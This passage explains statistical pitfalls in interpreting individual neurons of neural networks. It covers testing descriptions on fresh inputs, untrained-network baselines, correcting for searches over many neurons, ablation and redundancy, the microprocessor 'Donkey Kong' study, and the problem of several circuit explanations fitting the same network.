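The same paper also tested the scores on neurons whose correct description is known, such as those in a classifier's last layer, which each represent one class. On a scale where 1 means every correct description outranks every incorrect one, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, correlation computed on the biased sample 0.66, and a correlation based only on ranks 0.09.

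### Fresh inputs

A description usually fits the examples that suggested it, so it needs to be tested on new ones. For example, the final rule for Othello-GPT's neuron L1N421 fits all 50 games that its author used to write it, so those games can't confirm it. Fifty new games without an exception would be evidence for the rule, but at 95% confidence it could still fail in up to about 6% of games.

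The same applies to every choice that affects the score, including the threshold above which a neuron counts as "on". For Othello, the researcher should set aside whole games rather than single positions.

New inputs are most useful where rival descriptions of a neuron make different predictions. If "cats and cars" and "V shapes" lead to the same prediction for 99% of photographs, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten that can distinguish them. A researcher would learn more from 100 photographs chosen because the two predictions differ.

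### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to depend on the photographs, because the analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

An untrained copy of a network, with random weights, is a useful control because it has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies with random weights, because random layers preserve enough information about the words to classify the reviews about as well. Chance was therefore the wrong baseline for a claim about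 what BERT had learned.

Automatic descriptions have a similar problem. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. A language model described each autoencoder feature, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a passage were the ones that activated it. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, and scores were near chance only in a control that gave each word a new random list of numbers every time it appeared. In the smallest models, the trained versions scored noticeably higher.

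The descriptions of the random networks' features may have been accurate. A random network still treats a word in much the same way each time, so a feature can respond to one word, and "fires for this word" then describes it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different words, and found that the spread grew in later layers of the trained models but not in those of the randomised ones. A description can therefore be accurate and score highly even if training produced nothing worth describing. The experiment tested autoencoder features, so audits of neurons need their own random baseline.

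Randomising all the weights tests whether training matters at all, while keeping the trained embedding and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. In a smaller Pythia model, a probe could already predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the embedding, with an R² of about 0.45. A probe applied after random layers still reached about 0.38, so only performance above that level can be attributed to the trained layers.

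### The best of ten thousand

Researchers usually search a layer for the neuron that best matches an idea, and the best match will look good even if the idea is wrong. Suppose none of 10,000 neurons is related to a feature. On 100 inputs, a typical neuron's correlation with the feature would be within about 0.1 of zero. If the neurons' chance correlations were independent, the highest would be nearly 0.4. On 100 new inputs, that neuron's correlation would most likely fall back to within about 0.1 of zero.

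New inputs remove this kind of luck, but a random network can also contain neurons that match a feature reliably, as the Pythia experiment shows. The random networks therefore have to go through the same search as the trained one. For each, the researcher finds the best-matching neuron and records its score. The p-value, a measure of how easily chance could produce the result, is then

p = (1 + number of random networks whose best neuron scores at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

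With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Comparing the best neuron with the best neuron in each random network already accounts for the search. A researcher who instead compared each neuron only with its counterparts, and divided the threshold by 10,000 to correct for searching that many neurons, would need about 200,000 random networks.

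Randomly chosen neurons from the trained network are another useful baseline. If the description "proper names" scores almost as well for them as for the neuron it describes, the description is too broad or the scoring is too lenient.

### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Three claims about a neuron's effect are easy to confuse. A neuron is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour even on inputs that wouldn't normally do so. It is specific if changing the neuron affects that behaviour and little else. Testing each claim requires its own intervention, and testing specificity also requires matched controls.

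*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small network that shows why the distinction matters. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1.

| Intervention | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing either unit A or unit B alone changes nothing, because each is sufficient for an output of 1 and neither is necessary. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that the network uses neither, even though together they carry the whole signal. If the output were 1 only when both units were 1, each would be necessary and neither sufficient. Removing one would then have a large effect, although A and B would carry the same information as before.

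A weak ablation effect shows only that the network doesn't need the neuron. Redundancy differs from compensation because it can hide a neuron's role even if no other neuron changes its behaviour in response to the ablation. To show that the network doesn't use a neuron, a researcher would also have to ablate it together with others that might do the same job and, in a separate test, set it to a different value. A layer of 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, so testing them all takes a lot of compute, and researchers have to use the weights and activations to choose which groups to test.

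### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

A strong ablation effect can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscientists' methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers already know exactly how the chip works. The study treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

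Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3,510 transistors in a simulated microprocessor in turn and checked whether each of three video games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 each stopped one or two games, so some looked specific to Donkey Kong or to Space Invaders. But no transistor is dedicated to a particular game. Transistors help perform small operations such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs the missing operation. With only three games to compare, a general-purpose transistor could look specialised.

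The tuning curves Jonas and Kording measured were misleading in another way. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed, though none of the examples shown had a direct role in setting brightness. They suspect that activity and brightness both varied with the stage of the game. A synthetic stimulus that varied brightness while keeping the stage fixed could have tested this, but they only recorded the games as they ran.

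Neuroscientists disagreed about how far the warning applies to brains. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute calls the comparison provocative but misleading because brains are much more redundant than chips, their wiring changes with learning, and they have no software separate from the hardware. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory is more sympathetic and agrees that it isn't clear whether current methods could ever reveal how the brain computes.

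Like the chip, a trained neural network has fixed connections, and a researcher can record and change everything in it. It also resembles the brain in having redundancy and no separate program, since its weights are the program. Sejnowski's last point gives some reason to expect more specialised parts in a network than in a chip built to run any game. Because of redundancy, which he also discusses, ablations that have no effect are harder to interpret in a network than in the chip.

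Jonas and Kording also suggest that removing transistors would have taught them more if the chip had performed a simpler task, repeating one mathematical operation. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue more broadly in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* that interventions can show what causes a behaviour, but that understanding it usually requires first breaking it into its component steps. The modular-addition network is a favourable case because researchers knew exactly what it had to compute before they examined its neurons.

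### Several explanations that all fit

Several explanations can remain possible even when a task is fully specified. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They listed every part of the network that could run on its own, and 85 of these parts, or circuits, always gave the right answer. They also found an average of 536 consistent ways per circuit to interpret its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

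One set of activations can support two interpretations, as with a hypothetical neuron that computes ReLU(x + y), where x and y are each 0 or 1.

| x, y | Activation | "On" above 0.5 | "On" above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is the number of inputs that are on. If we say it fires when its activation is at least 1, it is an OR gate. If we raise the threshold to 2, it is an AND gate. Each description has perfect precision and recall at its own threshold, but explains only two thirds of the variance in the activations when all four input combinations are equally common. "Counts the inputs that are on" explains all of it. Testing how well a description predicts the strength of the activations can therefore rule out descriptions that correctly predict when the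 neuron fires.

Méloux and colleagues also started with two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons whose values matched each algorithm's steps. A match counted only if swapping in values from other inputs changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the effect levelled off after four gates. These counts come from networks with only two inputs, and some of the readings may differ only in minor ways, so we can't infer from them how many serious rivals a typical neuron hypothesis has. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten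 zeros from ones, which suggests that competing explanations aren't limited to tiny networks.

Preferring the simplest explanation isn't always enough to choose one. In the network with units A and B, a circuit that keeps only A gives the right output, as does one that keeps only B. Both are as small as possible, and the network is symmetric, so neither is simpler. Further interventions can rule out both. Setting A to 1 when X is 0 makes the real network output 1, which the explanation "only B matters" doesn't predict. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, leaving only the explanation that uses both units.

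Adding tests can only narrow the set of explanations that fit perfectly. The most useful tests are those for which the remaining explanations predict different results, like the ones Zhong and colleagues used to compare the Clock with the Pizza. If several explanations still fit, researchers can report them all and say what they have in common, which may include the claim about the neuron. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

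### Other training runs and other models

Jonas and Kording argue that results about one chip should carry over to other chips, as results about one animal should carry over to other animals. For neurons, the researcher has to say what should carry over to other networks. Training from a different random start can put the same function in a different neuron, so neuron 0 shouldn't be expected to do the same thing in both networks. The modular-addition networks, for instance, used a few waves in each run, but at different frequencies.

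Looking for a matching neuron in a new network means searching through thousands of candidates again, with the same risk of finding a good match by chance. The researcher should therefore choose the search method and the required score before examining the new network, and run the same search on untrained copies of it.

A few runs support only a modest claim about how often a type of neuron appears. If it appears in all of five runs, the true share of runs that produce it could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. If it appears in all of 20 runs, the lower limit rises to 86%.

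Even 20 training runs may share a network design and training data, and the neuron could depend on a peculiarity of either. For example, wheel spokes and clock markings in the training photographs may explain why InceptionV1's curve neurons slightly prefer curves with short lines sticking out. Researchers could test this explanation by retraining the network on photographs without wheels or clocks, but not by repeating the training on the same photographs.
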